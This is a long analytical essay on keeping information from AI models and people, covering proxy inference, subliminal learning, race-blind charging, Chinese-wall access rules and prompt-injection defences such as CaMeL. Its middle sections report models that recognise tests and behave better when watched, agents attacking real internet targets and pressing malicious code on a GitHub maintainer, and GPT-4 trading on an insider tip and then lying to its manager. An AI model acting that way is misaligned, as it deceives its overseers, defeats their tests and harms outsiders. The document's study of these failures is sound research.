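A decision can also depend on a proxy without the model inferring the hidden attribute. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested may have inferred that a speaker was Black, or they may have responded to the dialect itself because similar sentences appeared in unflattering contexts in their training data. The speaker is worse off either way, but telling the model not to consider race would not address the problem if the model never considered it. Rewriting the text in standard English would remove the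 cue in both cases, although it would also remove some of what the speaker said and how they chose to say it.

The studies of redacted CVs answer different questions. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* shows that gender can be recovered from the text, which makes discrimination possible. Tan and colleagues found that the clues left after redaction changed outcomes. A designer who finds that a model can guess a hidden fact still has to test whether changing the clues changes the decision.

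### Facts pieced together from training data

Data filtering faces the same problem on a larger scale. A developer may delete every document that states a fact but miss thousands that each give a small hint of it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model could combine such hints. They fine-tuned models on statements of the distances between various known cities and a place identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337". One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually determines which is correct. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without seeing any of the distances in its context or reasoning step by step.

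In other experiments, models that had seen only the results of single coin tosses could tell whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that larger models may be able to infer more of what was filtered out.

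The Paris experiment was easier in one important respect than reconstructing dangerous knowledge, because the model's earlier training had already covered Paris extensively and it only had to identify which familiar city fitted the distances. A model trained without a branch of virology would have to work out material that was absent from its training data. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored no better than chance on the harder version of their biology test, so at 6.9 billion parameters they had not reconstructed the subject from the remaining data. This result is reassuring for models of that size, but does not show what a much larger one could do.

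Traits can also pass through training data in a way that is harder to understand. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises one such effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the resulting numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, and may begin with "Purrfect!" before giving its answer.

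No reader could detect the teacher's preference for cats in the numbers, and the student does not seem to deduce it from them. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappears if the teacher and student start from different base models. Their explanation is that training a student to imitate a teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If the two began with the same weights, the changes that reproduce the teacher's numbers also reproduce some of its other tendencies.

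Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, in GPT-4.1-class models, and in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, the effect is less of a risk for developers who train all of a model's weights. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

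Subliminal learning concerns a trait such as a preference, not a body of facts, so it is not evidence that filtered knowledge of biology would return. It matters when a developer uses one model to write training data for another. Searching the data for unwanted content would not find a trait that the data never mentions. The word-by-word check on DatedGPT's training examples could not have found such a trait either. Subliminal learning is unlikely there, however, because the recent model that wrote those examples did not share a base model with DatedGPT.

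### Hiding the fact that a situation is a test

AI companies have a particular reason to hide from their models that a situation is a test. To find out whether a model would sabotage its work or deceive its users, a developer has to build a situation in which the model could do so without causing harm. If the model recognises that the situation is artificial, its good conduct may not carry over to real use. Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle depends on similar ignorance, because it must not know whether anyone will read its answer.

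By October 2025, models were already commenting on this. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Later measurements are more systematic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation:

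| Test | Model | Cases showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Same tests, extra-high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Same tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Same simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

The simulation gave the models fewer clues because it started from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept the earlier part of each conversation, and had the new model continue from there. Another model imitated the computer system's responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real one of two continuations, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% that perfect imitation would have given.

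In the original, real conversations, 0.76% of the agents' reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation. Part of the rise to 9.6% may be due to Astra itself, since several older models had produced the original conversations. OpenAI therefore considers the 42.6% figure more informative about how recognisable the simulation was. Scenarios that must contain an opportunity for sabotage, like Apollo's, are much harder to make convincing.

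Evaluation awareness has continued to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects that future versions will always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course.

These rates depend on what a model writes down. The news site Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did, so the true rate may be higher. Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the written rate can also be too high, because a model may mention the possibility of a test without believing it.

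### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model's awareness of a test distorts the result only if the model acts on that awareness. OpenAI calls any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming", and uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Another model reads the written reasoning and decides which cases count as oversight gaming. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not prove cause and effect.

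A more direct method is to tell the model that it is being tested and measure whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempted models to cheat, and added one line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the line made little difference to Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%.

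The experiment took only a few days, covered one task, and used a more obvious announcement than a model would normally meet. But it suggests that Fable 5.2 changes its behaviour when it learns that it is being measured. It also suggests that the model had not fully recognised the unannounced test, since otherwise the announcement would have added no new information. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other artificial scenarios, but it exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark.

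A model can also misjudge a real situation, as may have happened when cyber tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong in July 2026. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances over 122 attempts, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created an account on the software site GitHub and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to accept malicious code.

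The model's beliefs are unclear. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it concluded in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's early assessment that its analysis of the agent's beliefs "presents a mixed picture". Either the agent mistook real developers for characters in an exercise, which is a dangerous error, or it knew they were real and was willing to deceive them to complete a task.

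AISI had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. It placed the model in a simulated cyber challenge where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, those 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of danger.

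### What a test can show once the model may recognise it

Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share m of all the tests, its rate in the tests it does not recognise is

m / (1 − r)

If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% implies a rate of about 1.7% in unrecognised tests when it recognises 41% of all tests, and 20% when it recognises 95%. If it recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero regardless of how it acts elsewhere.

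The formula helps interpret one of Apollo's results. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Astra had the same underlying tendency as Sol, it would have had to recognise the test and behave well in more than 99.5% of runs to produce that result. Astra's visible reasoning showed such awareness in a far smaller share of runs. But Astra could have recognised the test much more often without saying so, and Apollo had only a few days for its tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment in either direction.

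OpenAI ran a related check on its coding simulation. Astra seriously misbehaved 53% less often than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% less often in tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, so open recognition of the test does not explain the improvement. Either model could still have recognised the test without saying so, though this is less of a concern than in Apollo's scenarios because the simulation closely resembles real work.

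The automated evaluator in Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, often rewinds a conversation and tries a different approach when the model shows awareness that it is being tested. This can make the scenario more convincing, but it can also select for conversations in which the model noticed the test and didn't mention it. The final transcripts would then understate how often the model noticed.

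Bad behaviour in a test is ambiguous too, because a model may be careless when it thinks nothing is at stake. OpenAI gives this as one reason to measure metagaming. But a model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is being tested is still dangerous, because it can mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected Claude to the open internet, and its actions reached real systems.

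## Race-blind charging and information barriers in working systems

In 2019 the San Francisco District Attorney's Office began using software to hide suspects' race from the prosecutors who decide whether to charge them. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors across the state to do something similar. Banks and law firms have kept information from their own staff for much longer, and computer scientists have adapted the idea to AI agents.

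### What the software hides

After an arrest, an American prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect or drop the case, often relying largely on a written police report. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that edits the report before the prosecutor reads it, removing any mention of race, hair and eye colour, people's names and nicknames, and the names of streets and neighbourhoods. It also removes police officers' names, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed.

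The software replaces each item with a label so that the prosecutor can still follow who did what. In an invented example, Lucy Johnson becomes "Victim 1" throughout, and the report no longer gives her attacker's race. The report still mentions his black jacket, because the software distinguishes the colour of clothing from a description of a person. The software also leaves gender in, since this can help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was one-sided.

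The prosecutor reads the edited report with a few basic details, such as the suspect's age and the proposed charges, and records a first decision. The options are "charge", "probably charge", "probably discharge" and "discharge". A day or two later, the same prosecutor sees the whole file, including photos and videos that would be hard to redact, and makes the final decision. If it differs from the first, the prosecutor must explain the change in writing.

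The final decision is therefore not blind. The procedure works only if prosecutors are reluctant to change a recorded decision without a good reason, or if having to explain the change in writing makes them notice when their reason is bad.

### What the San Francisco pilot found

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested the redaction on about 400 felony cases by measuring how well a person or a statistical model could tell which cases involved a Black suspect:

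| Who guessed, and from what | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model, alleged offences only | 0.63 |
| Annotator, redacted reports one at a time | 0.65 |
| Annotator, redacted reports in pairs | 0.70 |
| Model, redacted reports and basic case details | 0.75 |
| Model, full case information except the recorded race | 0.92 |

The annotator was a member of the research team experienced in reading the office's reports. Each pair in the test had exactly one report involving a Black suspect, so an AUC of 0.70 means picking that report 70% of the time. A prosecutor has to know the alleged offence, so 0.63 is about the lowest AUC that any useful redaction could achieve. The annotator did not do significantly better than 0.63, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concluded that the software came close to the practical limit.

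The model that read the redacted reports is a harder test, and it scored clearly above 0.63. Some of its advantage may have come from details the office kept on purpose, such as age and sex, and the rest from proxies in the text. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a prosecutor might notice cues their annotator missed. In a sample of 30 reports, the software also missed about 3% of the items it should have removed. The reports averaged 100 such items each, so it missed roughly three per report, and a single remaining surname could suggest someone's ethnicity.

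Redaction made little difference to the overall charging rate. These are the shares of cases that prosecutors eventually charged:

| Suspects | With a blind first review | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 47% | 53% |
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

The two columns contain different cases, so the large rise for Hispanic suspects may not be an effect of blind review. The researchers randomly selected up to 20 cases a day for blind review, but a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the blind step. After adjusting for the type of crime, the prosecutor and other differences, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of blind review for any group, though with so few cases they could have missed a moderate effect.

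The office also showed little sign of bias before the pilot. Over the previous six years, its prosecutors had charged Black, Hispanic and white suspects at similar rates once the researchers adjusted for the circumstances. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, likewise found no evidence of racial bias when they gave prosecutors written cases and randomly varied the suspect's race. If an office's prosecutors don't treat races differently, even perfect redaction will leave its charging rates unchanged. The pilot is therefore good evidence that an office can run the procedure, but almost no evidence about whether redaction would reduce bias where bias exists.

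### Why prosecutors changed their minds

The pilot's records of first and final decisions cover 416 cases:

| First decision, without race | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or probably charge | 187 | 95 |
| Discharge or probably discharge | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors reversed themselves in 144 cases, or 35%. They learned the suspect's race at the same time as many other things, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of race. For example, a video may show that the suspect acted in self-defence, or a witness may withdraw a statement. The pilot had no comparison group of prosecutors who recorded a first decision on an unredacted report, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds anyway.

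Most changes were towards leniency. Prosecutors chose to charge in 68% of cases in their blind decisions and in 57% in their final ones. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that a report without names may make people more punitive, or that prosecutors may expect the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it does. Prosecutors might also prefer to begin with "charge" because it is easier to explain dropping a case later than reviving one. If so, the requirement to explain changes, which is meant to protect the blind decision, distorts it.

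An office could separate the effect of race from the effect of new evidence by adding a step. The prosecutor would review the new evidence with race still hidden, as far as redaction allows, and record another decision before seeing the unredacted file. This would take people too long to do routinely. It would be much easier with a language model, since software can give each version of a file to a separate copy of the model that has no record of the other versions.

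### California's law

San Francisco used the software for only a few months. Yolo, a mid-sized county near Sacramento, built it into its case management system in 2021. The state legislature modeled a law on Yolo's process and passed it unanimously in 2022.

The law's minimum requirements are weaker than the pilot's. According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), state guidelines require prosecutors to remove only stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour or complexion. Prosecutors can redact just the narrative part of the police report if they leave the other, unredacted parts out of the first review. An office can comply and still leave in the street name of the arrest location. Prosecutors may also exclude whole categories of crime, including homicide, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes and gang crimes, as well as fights captured on video. Some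 of these exclusions have an obvious reason, since a prosecutor can't assess a hate crime without knowing who the people were. But together the exclusions remove many of the cases with the longest sentences from race-blind review.

The first review covers only whether to bring charges. The prosecutor chooses the specific charges later, after seeing the whole file, which could be a serious gap. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a study by Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi of 36,659 people in the federal system. It traced sentencing disparities between Black and white defendants mainly to prosecutors' initial charging decisions, particularly charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence. California's procedure would not directly prevent that kind of disparity, because the prosecutor knows the defendant's race when deciding whether to file such a charge.

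The law guards against wilful blindness. Someone other than the prosecutor does the redaction, and counties must keep data on changed decisions and the race of the suspects. The office as a whole still has the information it needs to look for bias. After a case ends, anyone can ask to see whether the decision changed and why, unless another law protects the explanation.

### Uneven adoption and the dispute over costs

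Many offices missed the deadline. Katz (2025), in *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*, told staff of the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office that its system would start between 28 February and 3 March. San Francisco, where the idea began, could not comply at first. Its district attorney said the office needed another $1.4 million a year for software and seven staff, according to GovTech's *Shifting to ‘Race-Blind’ Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys’ Technology*. The state attorney general's office did not know how many counties were behind, and the law sets no penalty.

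Some offices that did comply started with a limited set of cases. The San Bernardino County District Attorney began with cases from a single police agency in which the suspect was not in custody. The office exempted identity theft and computer fraud in addition to the categories the law exempts.

Poggio (2025) reported in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* that, by July 2025, 34 of California's 58 counties were using free software from the Computational Policy Lab, the research group behind the pilot. Other counties had hired private companies or built their own software. The lab had replaced its original program with OpenAI's GPT-4, which takes a minute or two to redact a case. The model has to read everything it hides from the prosecutor, so a county needs to check both what the model removes and what it leaves. If the model reworded an officer's account while removing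 a name, it could change the case without anyone noticing at the first stage.

Prosecutors who used the lab's software told it informally that blind review added about 20% to the time they spent on a case. Three local governments asked the state to repay their costs, and on 14 August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates ruled in their favour by six votes to none. Their estimates for the 2025–26 financial year differed enormously:

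| Claimant | Main method of redaction | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara County | Free software, with paid hosting and integration | $4,281,029 |
| City of Sacramento | Secretaries redact by hand | $244,555 |
| Sutter County | Commercial AI service | $21,120 |

These places differ in size, and Sutter had not yet counted its lawyers' extra time. Santa Clara's figure was high because it needed labour and contractors to connect several computer systems and get police departments to stop submitting cases on paper. The claimants put the statewide cost at $50 million. *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer, 2023) reports that a legislative committee had earlier estimated just over $3 million a year.

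The ruling covers costs from July 2023, but only for what the law requires. Redacting material outside the narrative is optional, so the state does not have to pay for it. A county that wants to hide more clues may have to pay for that itself.

### The randomised trial

Yolo's district attorney told Poggio that a study of the county's data had found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. Blind review may have removed a bias, or there may have been none to remove. Bias may also have persisted in the choice of charges, which a comparison of charging rates would not detect. More records from the same office would give a more precise charging rate but would not show which explanation is right. Researchers would also need similar cases that went through the ordinary procedure over the same period.

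Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, to make that comparison in a planned 49,000 cases at five sites. Software will randomly assign each case to the ordinary procedure or the two-stage one. The researchers will check whether the two-stage procedure narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and everyone else. They will also check whether it raises charging rates overall, since prosecutors might lose empathy for people whose names are hidden. If the existing gap is 2.75 percentage points and blind review removes 90% of it, the trial has about an 81% chance of detecting the effect.

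*Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?*, published by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, describes a broader plan with up to a dozen offices in California, Missouri and Washington state. In it, Chohlas-Wood says the nightmare scenario would be a well-intentioned policy that makes things worse. In July 2025, he expected to publish findings, possibly in 2026. The trial's registration, last updated in December 2024, gives no results, and neither does the project's page, the Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction*.

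Prosecutors in the blind group learn the suspect's race before the final decision, so the trial measures the combined effect of a blind first look, a written record and a duty to explain, none of which are part of the ordinary procedure. Even a clear result would therefore not show whether blindness itself works. If the gap narrows, it might be because prosecutors think harder when they have to review a case twice. The same prosecutors may also handle both kinds of case, and the habit of asking whether race matters could carry over to the unredacted ones. This would make blind review look less effective than it is.

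### Reforms that depend on seeing race

Any bias in the arrest or in the suspect's earlier convictions carries over into the case a prosecutor receives. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases reaching prosecutors still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods where most residents are Black or brown. Some public defenders want prosecutors to take race into account as a reason for leniency.

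Shaffer found that some prosecutors give less weight to a Black defendant's criminal record than to a white defendant's. In 336,000 court records from North Carolina between 2010 and 2019, each additional prior conviction raised a white defendant's chance of prison by 9.0 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points for a Black defendant with a similar arrest and record. When Shaffer surveyed 203 prosecutors and matched their answers to their cases, the difference came entirely from those who attributed racial disparities in sentencing more to bias than to differences in conduct. They probably regarded a Black defendant's record as a less reliable sign of what the person had done.

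A prosecutor who can't see race can't make that allowance, just as French employers who received anonymous CVs couldn't make allowances for applicants. In 2019, Black residents of North Carolina were 3.8 times as likely as white residents to go to prison. Shaffer estimated that a law requiring equal treatment of defendants with similar charges and records would have raised that ratio to 4.6, an increase of about 20%.

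That law would be much stricter than California's procedure. A California prosecutor could still make the allowance at the second stage, but would have to record the reason. The state's Racial Justice Act also bars prosecutors from seeking a conviction or sentence on the basis of race, so a candid explanation might create a legal problem. Blind charging could therefore discourage this kind of leniency without formally preventing it.

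The effect of hiding race can also change direction over time. Harrington and Shaffer (2025), in *Brokers of Bias in the Criminal System*, studied North Carolina defendants who faced mandatory prison unless prosecutors reduced their charges. In 1995, Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to get such a reduction, but by 2019 they were more likely. Hiding race could therefore have helped Black defendants at the start of the period and harmed them at the end. An office that adopts blind charging needs to keep measuring disparities, because its prosecutors may change.

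### A trading model with an insider tip

Prosecutors are not allowed to consider race in most charging decisions, and they have no obvious use for it outside the case. A bank's traders, however, could profit from a client's takeover plans, so banks restrict traders' access to those plans as well as forbidding their use.

A 2023 experiment at Apollo Research shows why the same reasoning might apply to AI. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a stock portfolio for a fictional company. The model's manager warned that the company was doing badly and needed better results. After the model failed to find promising trades, a colleague told it about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It usually bought the shares anyway,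 and then usually gave the manager a different reason for the purchase. Stronger prohibitions made this less common but did not eliminate it.

The researchers designed a single scenario to put the model under pressure, so the model's rate of misconduct doesn't estimate how often a real trading system would break the law. GPT-4 is also old, and newer models can follow an explicit rule much more closely, though not perfectly. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber challenge, GPT-6 Astra still attacked outside targets in 0.4% of runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. A bank that ran a trading agent thousands of times a day would see many violations even at that rate.

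A trading model that never receives the tip cannot misuse or conceal it. But the tip in the experiment came in an ordinary message from a colleague, so it would still have reached the agent if the bank had locked its takeover files but let the agent read everyone's messages. Barriers can also fail by accident, as in the Anthropic tests where a set-up error connected Claude to the open internet.

Human barriers have the same weakness. In January 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Morgan Stanley had failed to enforce the barrier between a desk that handled confidential sales of large blocks of shares and a trading division that was not supposed to know about them. Staff talked despite the bank's written policies. Regulators don't catch every failure, so a bank with no recorded breaches may have an effective barrier or poor surveillance. For AI agents, computer logs make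 it easier to check whether a barrier has held, provided that they record everything that enters the model's context.

### The Brewer-Nash rule

A consultant who advises one oil company shouldn't see the files of a competing oil company, but could safely advise a bank. A fixed list of permissions handles this badly, because the consultant may see either oil company's files until they have seen the other's. David Brewer and Michael Nash turned this restriction into an access rule for computer systems in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

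They sort files by company, and group competing companies into conflict classes. Let c(f) be the company that a file f belongs to, and k(f) its conflict class. Someone may open f only if every file g that they have already opened satisfies

c(f) = c(g) or k(f) ≠ k(g)

The new file must therefore belong to the same company as the old one or to a company in a different class. The consultant may open any file at first, but after opening one from Oil Company A, can no longer open files from Oil Company B. The consultant can still choose one bank. A firm serving five competing oil companies needs at least five consultants.

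This rule alone does not stop secrets from passing indirectly between competitors. Suppose Ann works for Oil Company A and a bank, while Ben works for Oil Company B and the same bank. Ann could copy a secret from Oil Company A into the bank's files, where Ben could read it without breaking the rule. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar a person from writing to one company's files if they can read another company's confidential information, unless someone has first disguised that information to hide which company it concerns. This restriction is severe, because Ann cannot write to the bank's files at all while she has access to Oil Company A's.

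Language models fit this rule better than people do in one way, because a fresh run starts without the information that earlier runs read. Ann may have to stay away from Oil Company A's competitors for as long as the information matters, but a fresh run can work for Oil Company B immediately. The system should therefore keep a separate access history for each run, and any notes a run saves for later should carry the same restrictions as the files it read.

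This advantage disappears if the firm trains one model on every client's documents, because the weights then carry information across the barrier. In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), its guidance on lawyers' duties when using generative AI, the American Bar Association warned that a tool that learns from what lawyers enter could reveal one client's information to a lawyer in the same firm who is barred from seeing it. It said lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering that client's confidential information into such a tool. Law firms can avoid the problem by using a model that does not learn from their documents and controlling which files enter each context.

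### Agents that plan without reading untrusted text

An agent that reads emails and web pages has a different problem, because strangers can put instructions in them. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker might send an email instructing the agent to forward the user's files to the sender. The developer can tell the model to ignore commands in documents, but those commands are still in its context. A safer design keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

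*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a system that divides work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, and sends him the document. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and extracts the two items. The planning model never reads the notes, so nothing in them can make it add a step.

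An attacker who has edited the notes could still supply the wrong address, and the program might then send Bob's document to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it, and checks the labels before every action. It might refuse to send a confidential document to an address that has no permission to read it, or ask the user first. The labels serve the same purpose as Brewer and Nash's restriction on writing, because they stay with the information after it leaves its original file.

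Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The barrier therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. Some loss is unavoidable in this design because the planner has to decide on its steps before the material is read. It can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever is on the to-do list in my latest email", where the user wants the untrusted text to determine the plan.

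These results come from a benchmark, not from a company's daily use. Real users might grow tired of approving actions and start clicking "yes" without reading, which would weaken the barrier in a way a simulation doesn't measure. The guarantees also depend on the rules someone writes for each tool, and they don't ensure that a document's contents are true. If a user asks CaMeL to pay an invoice and a fraudster has changed the amount, hiding the invoice from the planner won't reveal the fraud. A rule for the payment tool would have to catch it, or the user would have to notice it before approving the payment.

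## How to test that a model is ignorant

A designer who withholds a fact from a model still has to check that the fact doesn't influence the model's decisions. Tests range from asking the model, which establishes almost nothing, to altering its internal activity, which can show that inferring the fact changed its answers.

### Asking the model

The quickest check is to ask the model what influenced it, or to read the reasons it gives. The model fails if it cites the hidden fact, but the designer learns very little if it doesn't.

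Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six judge models pick the better of two factual answers, or of two short stories, and explain each choice. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a note that it dated from 1950 or from 2025, and then swapped the labels. These are some of the results:

| Judge model and texts | Label | Shift in choices (percentage points) | Explanations that mentioned the label |
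|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Recent or old | 71 towards recent | 0% |
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Recent or old | 30 towards recent | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 towards educated | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | Black or white author | 3 towards white | 46% |

A recent date can be a good reason to prefer a factual answer, but it is hard to see why it would make a story better. The last row shows the opposite error. Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity when ethnicity had little or no effect on the choice.

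In hiring, too, a model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signals of race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never acknowledged either. The reasoning from the forecasting models that used hindsight also showed no sign of it.

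### Checking what enters the prompt

Software can search every prompt for forbidden text before the model receives it, and any match counts as a failure. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a barrier in a study where some models scored others' answers. The software identified each tested model to the judges only by an opaque code and blocked the tested models from accessing files used in scoring. It also prevented anyone from silently overwriting the records of past runs. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling this arrangement "double-blind" because they deliberately gave the judges other information about each item. Anyone who claims that a system is blind should likewise specify what information is withheld and from whom.

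A text search finds only the clues it was written to find. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in the prompts it redacted, which a search for a list of names would not catch. A second model can look for less predictable clues. It will probably do better if asked narrow questions, such as whether the text names a university, than if asked generally about identifying details. Fox and colleagues found that specific checks worked better on clinical notes. Even a prompt that passes every check can contain proxies for the removed information.

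### Swap tests

In a swap test, the designer changes only the fact that should not matter and compares the model's decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers identical CVs under different names. A model fails if its decisions shift consistently in one direction.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. It accepts 70 only with the man's name and 40 only with the woman's, and makes the same decision on the other 890. The net shift is (70 − 40)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of men. McNemar's test checks whether the two kinds of changed decision are more uneven than coin tosses would be:

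(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) ≈ 8.2

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this shift.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this procedure for hiring, loans and university admissions. They used between 766 and 2,500 cases for each feature and found shifts of about 1.5 to 6 points that were mostly absent from the models' reasoning. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. However, the edits were often flawed. A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed features, because a swap is informative only if it changes nothing else that matters.

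The rest of the prompt has to be realistic too. When Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate, the gap between Black and white candidates was small in a simple hiring prompt. When they added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture, one model's gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. In three commercial models, asking for step-by-step reasoning removed a similar gap, but the gap came back when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

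A blinded system automatically passes an ordinary swap test because the swapped name never reaches the model. Running the test on the original file is still useful because it shows whether the name needed to be hidden. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that removing names from Japanese CVs eliminated nearly all of the models' preference for women and did not otherwise change the scores.

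To test the blinded version, the designer has to swap the remaining clues to the hidden attribute. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymised CVs. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Several models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. But no one can swap every proxy, and a college also suggests prestige and region, so the preference may not be due to race alone.

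### Guessing tests and blinding indices

A guessing test measures how well a guesser can recover the hidden fact from the remaining information. The guesser can be a person, a separate copy of the model, or a predictor trained on cases where the answer is known. A trained predictor is usually the toughest test, because it can learn from clues that a person would overlook.

Clinical trials have standard measures for this. Patients guess whether they received the real treatment or a sham one, and Bang's blinding index summarises the guesses in each group:

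(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

If 55 of 100 patients guess correctly, 25 guess wrongly and 20 answer "don't know", the index is (55 − 25)/100 = 0.30. Random guessing gives 0, and all correct guesses give 1. We would see 0.30 if 30 patients knew their treatment, 50 guessed at random and 20 declined to guess.

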